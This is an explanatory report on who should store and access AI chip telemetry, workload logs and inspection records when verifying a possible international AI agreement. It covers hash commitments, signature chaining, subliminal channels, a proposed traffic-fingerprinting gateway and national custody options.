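# Custody of AI compute monitoring data: national, bilateral and international holding, and split-key access

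## What monitoring of AI chips records, and why its storage is disputed

In compute monitoring, outsiders check how the owners of large numbers of AI chips use them. Researchers have developed it mainly to verify an international agreement on AI. If two rival states promised to limit the size of the AI models they train, or to test models before release, each would want evidence that the other was keeping its promise, and much of that evidence would come from data centres. No such agreement is in force. Anyone designing one has to decide who stores the evidence that sensors and inspectors gather, who can read it, and what the monitored state may refuse to hand over.

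The evidence would consist of three kinds of monitoring records. Chip telemetry is the stream of automatic measurements from chips and their surroundings, such as power, temperature, network traffic and location. A workload log lists which computations ran, on which chips, when and for how long. Inspection records are the notes, photographs, serial numbers and measurements that people make when they visit a site. The operator is the company or agency that runs the data centre, and the monitored state is the country where the centre stands. The monitoring side is the rival state or international body with the right to check. The custodian is whoever stores the records, whether or not it can read them. This could be the monitored state, the two rivals jointly, or an international body they choose.

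### Why an agreement would monitor chips

Developing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, takes chips, data, algorithms and skilled people, of which chips are the easiest to count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives several reasons for starting with chips. The computing power used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and it sits in large facilities that outsiders can detect. Governments can track or withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy a dataset. One company, TSMC, also makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

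*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that monitoring high-end AI chips limits the loss of secrecy. These chips are used for little besides large-scale AI, so monitoring them reveals little about other activity. Electricity use also leaves a large physical trace, but electricity has many other uses, so a regime that monitored it would capture much unrelated activity.

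Chips are still an imperfect target for monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state trying to cheat would spread a training run over many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. They conclude that monitoring may have to cover relatively small data centres, which would increase both the number of records and the number of companies whose business they describe.

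Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include monitoring devices on or beside the chips. Almost any agreement proposed so far would therefore produce inspection records, and about half would produce chip telemetry. Inspectors could start work now, but visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Telemetry and logs would have to cover the weeks between visits.

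### The records at an example site

Take an invented site of 100,000 chips in State A, which inspectors and instruments check on behalf of State B. All the figures for it are illustrative. Its records might include entries like these:

| Kind of record | Source | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | Sensors in or beside the chip | Chip 48,213; 12 March, 14:02:07.31; power 640 watts |
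| Workload log | The operator's scheduling software | Job 5512, training; 16,384 chips in halls 2 and 3; 3 March 06:00 to 29 March 18:30; customer C-114 |
| Inspection record | Visiting inspectors | Hall 2, row 14, rack 7; 64 chips; photographs of all serial numbers; seal on rear door intact |

Telemetry accounts for nearly all of the volume. If each chip yields 100 8-byte readings a second, the site produces 80 megabytes a second, or about 6.9 terabytes a day. The total depends heavily on the sampling rate. In an experiment on a single chip, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded almost 200,000 readings a second at 2 bytes each. At that rate, the example site would generate about 3.5 petabytes a day, roughly 500 times as much, which is probably too much for anyone to keep in full for long.

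The workload log is much smaller, but the argument for compliance depends on it. Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure they call compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a registry of what its chips did and the monitoring side tests whether the registry is correct. The two sides then check whether enough chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) remain unexplained to hide a forbidden training run. The example site has 74.4 million chip-hours in March, so if verified entries explain 72 million, 2.4 million are left over. Whether that should reassure State B depends on how many chip-hours a forbidden run would need.

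### What a rival could learn from them

State B needs these records to judge compliance. Its intelligence services would also like to have them, for reasons unconnected with the agreement.

A chip draws current in a different pattern when it is training a model than when it is answering users' requests (inference). Kimpson cites two earlier studies from 2026. In one, software separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy from the current alone, even for families of models absent from its own training examples. In the other, software reached 98 per cent using the chips' built-in telemetry, across nine types of chip. A further test in the first study detected each optimiser update, the moment when a training run adjusts the model's internal numbers. A trace detailed enough to show State B that training is under way therefore also shows when the run began,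 when it stalled and how long each step took. A specialist who knew the number of chips involved could probably draw some conclusions about the model from those timings. Telemetry of this sort would not disclose the model itself or its training data, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that meters measuring power and communication patterns cannot confirm the internal details of a computation.

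The workload log lets a reader replace much of this guesswork with calculation. Job 5512 occupied 16,384 chips for 636.5 hours, or about 10.4 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the run took about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of operations. Someone reading a year of such entries could see how fast State A's leading developer was scaling up and how often its runs failed, and might guess when the next model was due.

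Logs can also expose customers. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A list of who rents what would help enforce such a policy, even if the list came from an agreement unrelated to trade.

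The data needed to check a log entry may be more sensitive than the entry itself. One way to test a log is to rerun part of a job and compare the results. Baker and colleagues explain that this requires somebody to keep the training data or the users' prompts, which might include individuals' medical data or a state's classified intelligence.

Photographs and floor plans from inspections are as useful to a saboteur as to an inspector, because they show where power and cooling enter a building, which doors have seals and which corners the cameras miss. Serial numbers identify individual chips, so they might also reveal that some of them arrived in breach of another country's export controls.

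Some of this information is not secret. According to an article in War on the Rocks, data centres and their power sources are visible infrastructure. State B's satellites would have found a site of 100,000 chips long before any inspector arrived, so confirming its location and approximate size would do State A little harm. Disclosing the timing of runs, the names of customers or the interior of the building would do much more harm, because State B could not easily learn these any other way. The UN board warns that even location and computing capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information. That caution seems right for a military site or one that State A had kept hidden.

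States may leave an activity out of an agreement because verifying it would be too intrusive. The same War on the Rocks article notes that the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks produced a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive verification. States that cannot agree on who holds the records might likewise settle for an AI agreement that leaves out whatever is hardest to check.

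### Four requirements that conflict

Whoever holds the records, both sides want them to be genuine, complete, confidential and available. Records are genuine if they came from the real instruments and nobody has altered them since. They are complete if no chips, halls or weeks are missing, and confidential if nobody reads more than the agreement allows. They are available if, when a dispute arises, they still exist and the people entitled to open them can do so.

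State A cares most about confidentiality and State B about the other three. But State A also benefits from genuine and available records if it has to rebut a false accusation.

Testing records for tampering doesn't show whether any are missing. If the operator hands over unaltered telemetry from halls 1 to 4 but nothing about hall 5, every reading would pass the test. State B can find the gap only by comparing the telemetry with other evidence, such as an inspector's count of the chips or the site's total power consumption, which means collecting more records and exposing more of the site.

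Keeping less data would limit the exposure. Baker and colleagues list several options for the training data and prompts needed for re-running, including storing only a small random sample, or deleting the data after a short period, perhaps days, if no discrepancy has turned up. A sample can show that the jobs in it matched their descriptions, but it cannot replace a count of chip-hours, which has to include every chip. Early deletion relies on suspicion arising early. If an engineer at the example site told State B in September about a forbidden run in March, records kept for one week would have been deleted months before.

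The case for deleting records early rests on confidentiality, because nobody can steal or misuse records that no longer exist. Cost is not a good reason. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running a large model. They use a 2024 price of $90 for a 2-terabyte drive. One copy of a year's telemetry from the example site, about 2,500 terabytes, would fit on roughly 1,260 of these drives. They would cost about $114,000, a trivial sum for a facility of that size.

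The choice of where to store the records also involves a trade-off between availability and confidentiality. If the operator holds the only copy, State A can be fairly sure that State B is not reading it, but State B has no protection if the operator destroys the records and blames a disk failure when State B asks to see them. If State B has its own readable copy, it can consult the records at any time, but its intelligence services can read them too.

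Proving that a record is genuine requires sensors that both states trust. State B would have most confidence in sensors it designed itself, but State A has good reason to suspect that a foreign device in its server hall does more than measure power. If State A supplied the sensors, State B would worry that they could falsify the record. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet the devices, and the UN board calls for multilateral audits of hardware and software to rule out backdoors.

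One response to these conflicts is to have a program read the records instead of people. As an article in Lawfare describes it, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can verify that the right program ran on the right data while seeing only the result. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) combines special-purpose verification hardware in data centres with a separate facility, verified by both sides, for running such computations. In the most restrictive case, the output is a single yes or no. Baker and colleagues point out that even a few kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm or small amounts of training data, which is a good reason to keep it that short. But a one-word answer gives State A little basis for contesting a "no" and State B nothing to examine if it doubts the program that produced a "yes". Private computation also does not solve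 the storage problem, because the records must still be complete and unaltered when the program runs.

### The cryptographic tools

Four terms from cryptography recur in nearly every proposal for handling such records.

A hash is a short string of fixed length, commonly 32 bytes, that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size, whether one log entry or a whole day's 6.9 terabytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. If the procedure is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which the monitoring side captures, hashes and timestamps all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. If the monitoring side later asks, the operator has to show that the workloads it declared correspond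 to that traffic. A hash that one side hands over early to allow this kind of later check is called a commitment.

Encryption software uses a key, which is a long secret number, to scramble a file so that only someone with the right key can restore it. A custodian who lacks the key can therefore store encrypted records for years without being able to read them.

A digital signature shows which device produced a record and that the record has not changed since. The device uses a private key, which it never reveals, to compute a tag for each record, and anyone with the matching public key can check the tag. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that would attest to their own location in this way. A chip would answer servers around the world, using its private key to show which chip is answering, and the response times would limit how far it could be from each server. They note that anyone who extracted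 the private key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

These tools serve the four requirements unevenly. Hashes and signatures help show that a record is genuine, and encryption keeps it confidential. None of them can reveal that an operator never installed a sensor, so completeness still depends on inspectors and cross-checks. Encryption also makes availability less certain, because a custodian who loses the only key in effect loses the records. Much of the argument over custody is therefore about who holds the keys.

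### Where diplomacy stands

In late September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The passages from both announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention inspections, chip monitoring or stored data. The American announcement uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one uses the ordinary term. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define "incident".

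An incident channel carries warnings that one side chooses to send, so it does not need the kind of custodian discussed here. Monitoring records matter most when one side would prefer to send nothing. Even for the channel, public statements had not specified by mid-November who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

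Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, Bessent reported an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne did not mention how either side would check this. At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged safety coordination (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

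American resistance to global rules is relevant to the choice of custodian. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by Stan). An international body holding records about American data centres would presumably face that objection, but an arrangement between the two governments alone might avoid it.

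Calls to go further come from outside government. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A report by the think tank IFP recommends using the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University addresses custody more directly, arguing in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that well-designed AI systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and that those records need not "sit with the developer alone".

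*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most substantial joint work so far, published by American, Chinese and British experts through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026. It examines how the United States and China could turn AI governance goals into concrete claims that each can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and describes their mechanisms as varying in maturity. The abstract calls for further research, testing and engagement with public authorities to find mutually acceptable arrangements, but it does not mention who would store the resulting records.

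## How records are sealed so that later tampering shows

An operator can keep every original record on its own disks and still be unable to alter one unnoticed. This requires giving the monitoring side a commitment to each record soon after the sensor produces it, before either side knows which records will matter. State B then stores short hashes that it cannot turn back into readings, and State A keeps the readings.

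### From a reading to a challenge

For one chip at the example site and one minute of telemetry, the procedure would run like this:

1. The sensor beside chip 48,213 takes 6,000 power readings between 14:02 and 14:03 and signs the batch with its private key.
2. A device at the site computes the 32-byte hash of the signed batch.
3. The hash travels to State B, which stores it with the time of arrival.
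4. The batch itself, 48,000 bytes long, stays on the operator's disks.
5. In September, State B challenges that minute. The operator produces the batch, perhaps in a guarded audit room, and a computer there hashes it again. If the result equals the hash that State B received in March, the batch has not changed since.

State B needs both the signature and the hash. An operator that extracted the sensor's private key could sign an altered batch in September, but could not change the hash already in State B's files. Without the signature, the operator could commit to made-up readings in March.

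*CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes how Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, handles the first step in its arms-control sensors. Each sensor signs its data at the source and numbers its messages in sequence. The sensor's enclosure destroys the private key if it detects tampering. The numbering lets State B see that a message is missing if 7,001 and 7,003 arrive without 7,002.

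One hash per chip per minute comes to 100,000 × 1,440 × 32 bytes, or about 4.6 gigabytes a day, compared with 6.9 terabytes of readings. Larger batches, such as one per hour, would reduce this further, but the operator would have to disclose a whole hour of readings to prove one minute, and a single corrupted reading would stop the whole hour from matching its hash. The operator would also have more time to falsify readings before the hash left the building.

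### Hash trees and random checks

A hash tree shrinks the commitments without enlarging the batches. Each minute, the device at the site joins that minute's 100,000 hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until, after 17 rounds, a single 32-byte hash remains, called the root. State B receives 1,440 roots a day, or about 46 kilobytes.

The root still depends on every reading beneath it. To prove what chip 48,213 did at 14:02, the operator supplies that chip's batch and the 17 neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, which add only 544 bytes. State B uses these to recompute the root and compares the result with the root on file. Any change to the batch would produce a different root. If each registered chip has a fixed place in the tree, leaving one out would also create a gap that a challenge could expose.

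One root could cover a whole day's 144 million hashes, but the operator would then have up to a day to rewrite its readings. State B would gain almost nothing from the reduction in data, since 46 kilobytes is already trivial.

Commitments can go missing on the way to State B because they are sent from inside State A's building. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that the monitoring devices sign the roots of a growing hash tree. State B could then tell from a later root that an earlier commitment had never arrived.

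State B needs to open only a small random sample. If a fraction *p* of the records would fail a check, the chance that *n* random checks catch at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. By Cankaya's figures, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one failure if 1 per cent of records would fail, and 3,000 checks have about the same chance if 0.1 per cent would. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the site. At the example site, 0.1 per cent of a day's chip-minutes equals 100 chips running all day, and 3,000 batches contain only 144 megabytes. The operator must not be able to predict which batches State B will choose.

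### Records that a rival could guess

A hash hides a record only if nobody can guess what the record contains. Suppose State B already knows the size and dates of Job 5512 and wants to find out which of 500 likely customers ordered it. It can write out all 500 possible log entries, hash each one and look for a match, which would take an ordinary computer a fraction of a second.

The usual defence is to add a long random value to the entry before hashing it. The operator stores this value with the original and reveals it only if State B challenges the entry. State B would have to guess both the customer and the random value, which is infeasible if the value is 32 bytes long. The operator cannot change the random value later, because the hash covers it.

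A minute of telemetry is much harder to guess than a log entry, because 6,000 noisy readings can combine in an enormous number of ways. Chatbot text falls in between. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* considers a model that sends its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. If each token is hashed separately and there are about 200,000 possible tokens, an eavesdropper needs only a table of 200,000 hashes to read everything. Specialised hardware computing 200 trillion hashes a second could test 5.2 × 10^20 guesses in a month, enough to cover any sequence of three tokens, or about seven if only 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each one. The paper recommends hashing at least ten tokens together. It adds that hashing 100 network packets together would remove the problem, as would including unpredictable timestamps in the messages.

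Random values also let State A disclose part of a record. If the operator hashes each field of a log entry separately, with its own random value, and joins the hashes in a small tree, it can later reveal the dates and the number of chips while withholding the customer. State B can still check that the disclosed fields belong to the original entry. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes an arms-control device, the Red Box, that serves the same purpose by a different method. It combines secret and public keys so that the host state can review and redact sensor data before forwarding it, without weakening the monitoring side's confidence in the rest.

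### Simmons's problem

Hard questions about sealed records came up in the early 1970s, when Sandia was designing seismic stations that the United States would place on Soviet territory to check compliance with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Gustavus Simmons recounts in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988) that the Soviet Union, as host, had to be able to read everything that left the station, because the Americans could otherwise have used it to send other information. The United States had to be sure that the Soviets could not forge data to hide a test. If it wanted to report a violation to the United Nations or NATO, it also had to convince people who trusted neither side.

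A single shared key cannot meet all these needs. The station uses the key to compute a short tag for each message, and the receiver checks the tag by repeating the calculation, so anyone who can check a tag can also produce one. The Soviets could forge messages if they had the key, but without it they could not tell whether the tag contained something besides a checksum.

In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues settled for a compromise in which the station sent its readings unencrypted with a short encrypted tag, and the Americans handed over the key after the transmission. The Soviets could then confirm that the tag was correct, while the station switched to a new key. By changing keys often, the designers could shorten the time the Soviets had to trust a tag they could not yet check to little more than the delay of a two-way satellite link, but they could not eliminate it.

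Digital signatures, which cryptographers developed a few years later, solved that problem. The station would sign each message with a private key known only to the United States, and the Soviets could check the message with the public key before letting it leave the country. But because the Americans knew the private key, the Soviets could dismiss an incriminating message as an American forgery, and the Americans could not prove otherwise to the third party.

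Sandia addressed this by chaining several signatures. The host, the monitoring side and the arbiter each build their own signing device and install it in the borehole. Each device has a private key that only its owner knows. The data pass through all three devices in turn, and everyone receives all the public keys. A forger would need all three private keys. If the host published its own key to cast doubt on the record, the other two signatures would still authenticate it. Simmons also considers the worst case for the monitoring side, in which everyone else conspires against it. The monitoring side would still know which messages were genuine but could no longer prove it to outsiders.

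Simmons presented this as a complete technical solution, after nearly two decades of work, in another 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. Each participant has to trust only the part it supplied, and every participant can read all the data. Sandia later recommended public-key authentication for the stations of the test-ban treaty's monitoring network in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*.

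*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, points out that a government could disown a signed message by claiming that the official in charge of the private key had defected. The station therefore had to generate its keys internally, after both sides had sealed it. To deter hidden functions, one side could build several identical devices and let the other choose some to take apart.

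Anderson estimates that the seismic stations produced around 10^8 bits a day, or 12.5 megabytes. The example site produces about 550,000 times as much telemetry. Chaining signatures on each reading would be burdensome at that scale, but with a hash tree the three parties need to sign only 1,440 roots a day. Each party's device would have to compute the root itself from the readings, since otherwise it would be signing a number supplied by the operator.

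### Hidden channels inside signatures

A signature can also carry a secret message, through what Simmons called a subliminal channel. His paper *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985) gives a minimal example. Suppose the monitoring side has secretly built its station with two private keys whose signatures pass the same public check. The host checks a message, finds exactly the agreed seismic data and lets it through. The monitoring side, which knows both keys, works out which one the station used. The first key means 0 and the second means 1, so each message secretly carries one bit.

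Real signature schemes can leak far more. In the ElGamal scheme, the signer holds a secret number *u* and picks a fresh random number *r* for each message *m*. The signature is a pair of numbers, *x* and *y*. The signer computes *x* = *w*^*r* mod *p*, where *w* and *p* are public, and chooses *y* so that *m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1). Outsiders cannot check that *r* was random. The signer can therefore use a secret message as *r*, and a partner who knows *u* can solve the same equation to recover *r*. The signature still passes every test, and the hidden channel can carry as much information as the open one.

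Research on such channels began with a flaw in an arms-control proposal. According to Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, the Carter administration considered shuttling 100 missiles among 1,000 silos so that the Soviet Union could not tell which ones to attack. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report one signed bit showing whether a missile was there, so that Moscow could count the missiles without locating them. But ten bits hidden in the signature would have been enough to identify the silo, since ten bits distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The recipient would not have needed the sensor's private key to read them. With a common type of signature, the sensor could have tried random numbers until the bits at ten agreed positions encoded the silo's number, which takes about 1,000 attempts. The United States never adopted the scheme.

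At the example site, ten hidden bits in one signature per chip per minute would add up to 180 megabytes a day. Ten bits could encode the length of the latest training step to about one part in a thousand, which would be useful to State B's intelligence services.

A rigged sensor could still leak information even if the signatures stayed at the site and only hashes were sent. If the sensor picked the random value for each record, it could try different values until the hash began with the bits it was built to send. The simplest fix is for State A's equipment to supply the random value, because State A has no motive to leak its own secrets. For signatures, Anderson recommends a scheme such as RSA that leaves the signer no random choice.

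Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, placed an active warden between sender and receiver, a role the host country could play in treaty verification. In his signature protocol, the sender first commits to a random number, the warden then names another, and the sender must sign with their product. Neither party controls the result, so neither can hide a message in it. The sender can still convey something by refusing to finish, but the warden would notice.

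### Fingerprinting everything that leaves a data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by Naci Cankaya and four co-authors in April 2026, applies the same ideas to whole AI data centres. A Secure Gateway Device hashes all incoming and outgoing traffic. The operator could still run a forbidden job, but the design aims to stop the results from leaving the data centre.

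The gateway has to prevent two kinds of leak. State B's hashing equipment handles State A's unencrypted traffic and might send secrets back to State B. The operator might also try to send results past the tap undetected. Neither side can rule out these leaks by inspecting the other's chips. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which even an electron microscope would not readily reveal. He also notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

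The gateway therefore relies on optical splitters. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that light from one passes into both. It contains no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope. State B's processor hashes the traffic and sends the hashes home over a fibre with a splitter on it, which gives the operator an identical copy. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic and would see at once if State B's device had sent anything else.

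The operator also retransmits the hashes on its own schedule, so that State B's device cannot signal through small variations in timing or light. A second splitter lets State B confirm that the operator did not alter the hashes in transit. The gateway does not send timestamps, because their last digits could hide information. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive.

An active warden limits the operator's own opportunities to smuggle data. Network packets have header fields that the sender can fill almost freely, such as the port number for a connection. Choosing port 5000 or 5001 conveys one bit, so 1,000 connections a second can carry about 10 megabytes a day. The warden overwrites these fields with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly. Each side's device commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. As in Desmedt's protocol, neither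 side can influence the result. The warden also releases packets at fixed intervals.

The operator keeps the original traffic and a list showing which requests and responses each hash covers. Cankaya's June paper, which fits the taps into a larger verification system, turns this list into a manifest of claims. One claim might be that a certain run of hashes covers the answer to a certain request. State B can use the manifest to choose what to challenge, and the computers that examine the originals can test whether the claims are true. If an original is missing or does not match its hash, the operator fails the challenge outright.

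The April paper estimates that 100,000 chips serving users at full speed would produce up to 1,260 petabytes of original traffic to store each year, about 500 times the example site's telemetry. Disks for that would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. State B would need another 200 petabytes if every packet had its own hash, or 2 petabytes with one hash for every 100 packets. These figures are deliberately pessimistic, as they assume no compression and a separate packet for every token.

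### What exists so far

Nobody has built the gateway, but the April paper describes a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. In the paper's worst-case estimate, a site of 100,000 chips would send out roughly 320 gigabits a second, around 8,000 times as much. Part of the gap comes from the simulation's use of Python, a slow language for this purpose, and most of the components exist in faster forms. The paper calculates that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could do all the hashing with 13 per cent of its capacity. Cankaya reports that Germany's main stock exchange already uses 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp its network traffic.

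The warden needs more work. The most advanced one Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed network switch from Rice University. He expects a treaty to require one wired into a purpose-made chip, which does not yet exist. The April paper estimates that a demonstration gateway would cost a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus comparatively cheap parts. Specialists would then have to attack it, which is the most important test for a device meant to withstand a government.

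The gateway would also leave one large hidden channel open. AI models generate text partly at random, and chips round numbers slightly differently, so rerunning a request does not always give the same answer. An inspector has to allow for these differences, and an operator could hide data in them. The April paper estimates the channel's capacity at 0.1 bits per token. If the operator controlled every response at a site with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, the channel would carry 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

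The remedy is to make reruns match exactly. The April paper cites recent work showing that this is possible under fixed conditions, including software that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released for a large production model. The operator would have to log details such as how many requests the chips processed together. Until inspectors can rely on exact reruns, the gateway seems to work well for committing an operator to a record of its traffic but poorly for keeping a finished model inside the building.

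Training is harder to cover than inference. For inference, Cankaya suggests putting a tap around each group of a few hundred chips. A large training run spreads over far more chips, which exchange enormous volumes of data. State B would need either a single perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on its internal networks, where it could probably sample only part of the traffic. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether optical splitters work at the speeds of these internal networks. An agreement that limited the size of training runs would therefore depend on monitoring technology that is less developed than the technology for inference.

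### False inputs, missing chips and lost originals

All these methods protect a record only after the sensor has produced it, so they cannot show whether the original reading was accurate. Simmons's 1988 solution assumes that cheating can happen only through manipulation of the data. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, uses "authentication" for two separate tasks: confirming that nobody altered the data, and confirming that the equipment reports accurately.

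At seismic stations, engineers put the instruments in a steel tube at the bottom of a borehole and filled the hole with concrete, so the seismometers would have detected anyone trying to dig them out. A power sensor in a server hall has no such protection. The operator could power a chip through a second cable that bypassed the sensor, or attach the sensor to a different chip doing harmless work. Cankaya's design relies on guards, cameras and surprise inspections to catch such tampering, and would need them even if all the cryptography worked.

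Chips outside the system produce no hashes, so finding them still requires inspectors and satellites. The gateway has a similar weakness, since it monitors only the cables that pass through it. Data can also leave the building by radio or over power lines. Cankaya considers it more realistic to limit these routes to less than a few thousand bits a second than to eliminate them.

A hash cannot restore a lost original. Suppose the operator keeps one copy of its telemetry and 1 per cent of its disks fail over a year, an invented but ordinary rate. State B makes 3,000 random checks and finds about 30 records missing. Treating every missing record as a violation would wrongly implicate an honest operator, but excusing them all would let a dishonest one destroy incriminating records and blame disk failure. Cankaya describes the same difficulty with mismatched hashes, which could result from cheating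 or from a stray cosmic ray flipping a bit. He proposes testing beforehand to learn how often innocent errors occur, and agreeing on a procedure for investigating the rest.

Keeping a second copy would solve much of the problem of lost records. At the disk prices used earlier, duplicating a year of telemetry from the example site would cost about $114,000. If the operator kept the copies in separate buildings and replaced failed disks promptly, accidental losses would be rare. The agreement could then set a very low allowance for lost records and treat anything above it as a breach. That would deter the operator from destroying evidence, but State B would still not learn what the missing records contained.

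## National and bilateral custody

Under national custody, the operator or an agency of State A's government stores the readings, logs and photographs and shows particular ones to State B's representatives on request. State B holds only hashes, which work as commitments even if no original record leaves State A. Under bilateral custody, each rival holds readable data about the other. The United States and Russia exchanged data on their nuclear missiles this way for most of the period from 1994 to 2023.

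### Who holds chip telemetry today

Most chip telemetry stays with the company that runs the chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, supplies software that lets an operator read each chip's power, temperature, utilisation and errors. The operator decides what to keep and for how long. A cloud company also has scheduling and billing records showing who rented which machines. At the example site, national custody would mostly mean forbidding the operator to delete the data it already collects, and adding signed sensors and hashes.

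Nvidia has started offering to be a second holder. In December 2025 it announced optional monitoring software for data centres. The customer installs a program that sends readings from each machine to a portal on Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can follow power use, utilisation and faults across all its chips. Nvidia described the program as read-only, meaning it cannot change a chip's settings. Nvidia had also built an option to estimate which country a chip is in from its response times. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions demonstrations of such checks on Nvidia's H100 chips.

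A vendor's portal would be a poor place to keep treaty evidence. An operator that wants to hide its activity can decline to install the software, or might feed it false readings from machines it controls. If the data centre is outside the United States, an American company would also hold its telemetry, and a US court could order the company to hand it over. The foreign state would take on many of the disadvantages of bilateral custody and receive nothing in return.

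The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require chipmakers to include technology for verifying the location of their chips before exporting them (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, supporters want it because smuggling routes run through many countries and companies, and the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls has very limited resources. A July 2025 draft would have the Commerce Department set the standards (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved a version. By mid-July 2026 the bill's backers expected it to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, though *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) described the defence bill's fate as uncertain.

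The act serves export control, so it would give the United States data about chips abroad without giving other countries data about chips in America. Its opponents mostly object on security grounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location checks would weaken the systems that the chips power. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal by supporters, quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. The clause does more to address concerns about remote shutdown than about new security holes, since even a simple location check needs keys and software that attackers could target.

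China raised similar fears before any such law existed. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The regulator published no technical evidence with the summons and may have acted partly to promote Chinese chips. Still, the dispute suggests that Beijing would distrust a monitoring feature controlled by an American company. An agreement would probably have to let Chinese engineers inspect the feature and keep its readings in China.

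### Keeping the records at home

National custody requires the least of State A, because its companies' secrets stay under its own law and the two rivals do not need to found a new organisation. State B's hashes also make the arrangement much stronger than a promise to keep honest records.

State A would have to choose between company and government storage. A company that kept its own records would not have to show its customer list to the government, but the government would need the legal power to make the company produce a record when State B challenged it. Storing everything in a government archive would speed up the response to a challenge, but it would also give State A's security services a detailed view of domestic industry. Companies might resist that as strongly as they would resist foreign inspectors. In either case the agreement binds State A, so State A would be responsible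 if a company's records went missing.

The main weakness is that State A can stop cooperating. It might close the audit room when State B asks about a suspicious week in March, much as Iran withheld recordings from IAEA cameras after February 2021. State B could infer from the refusal that something was wrong, or that relations had collapsed for another reason, but the refusal would not give it evidence to persuade a third country. A short deadline for answering challenges would at least make the refusal a clear breach.

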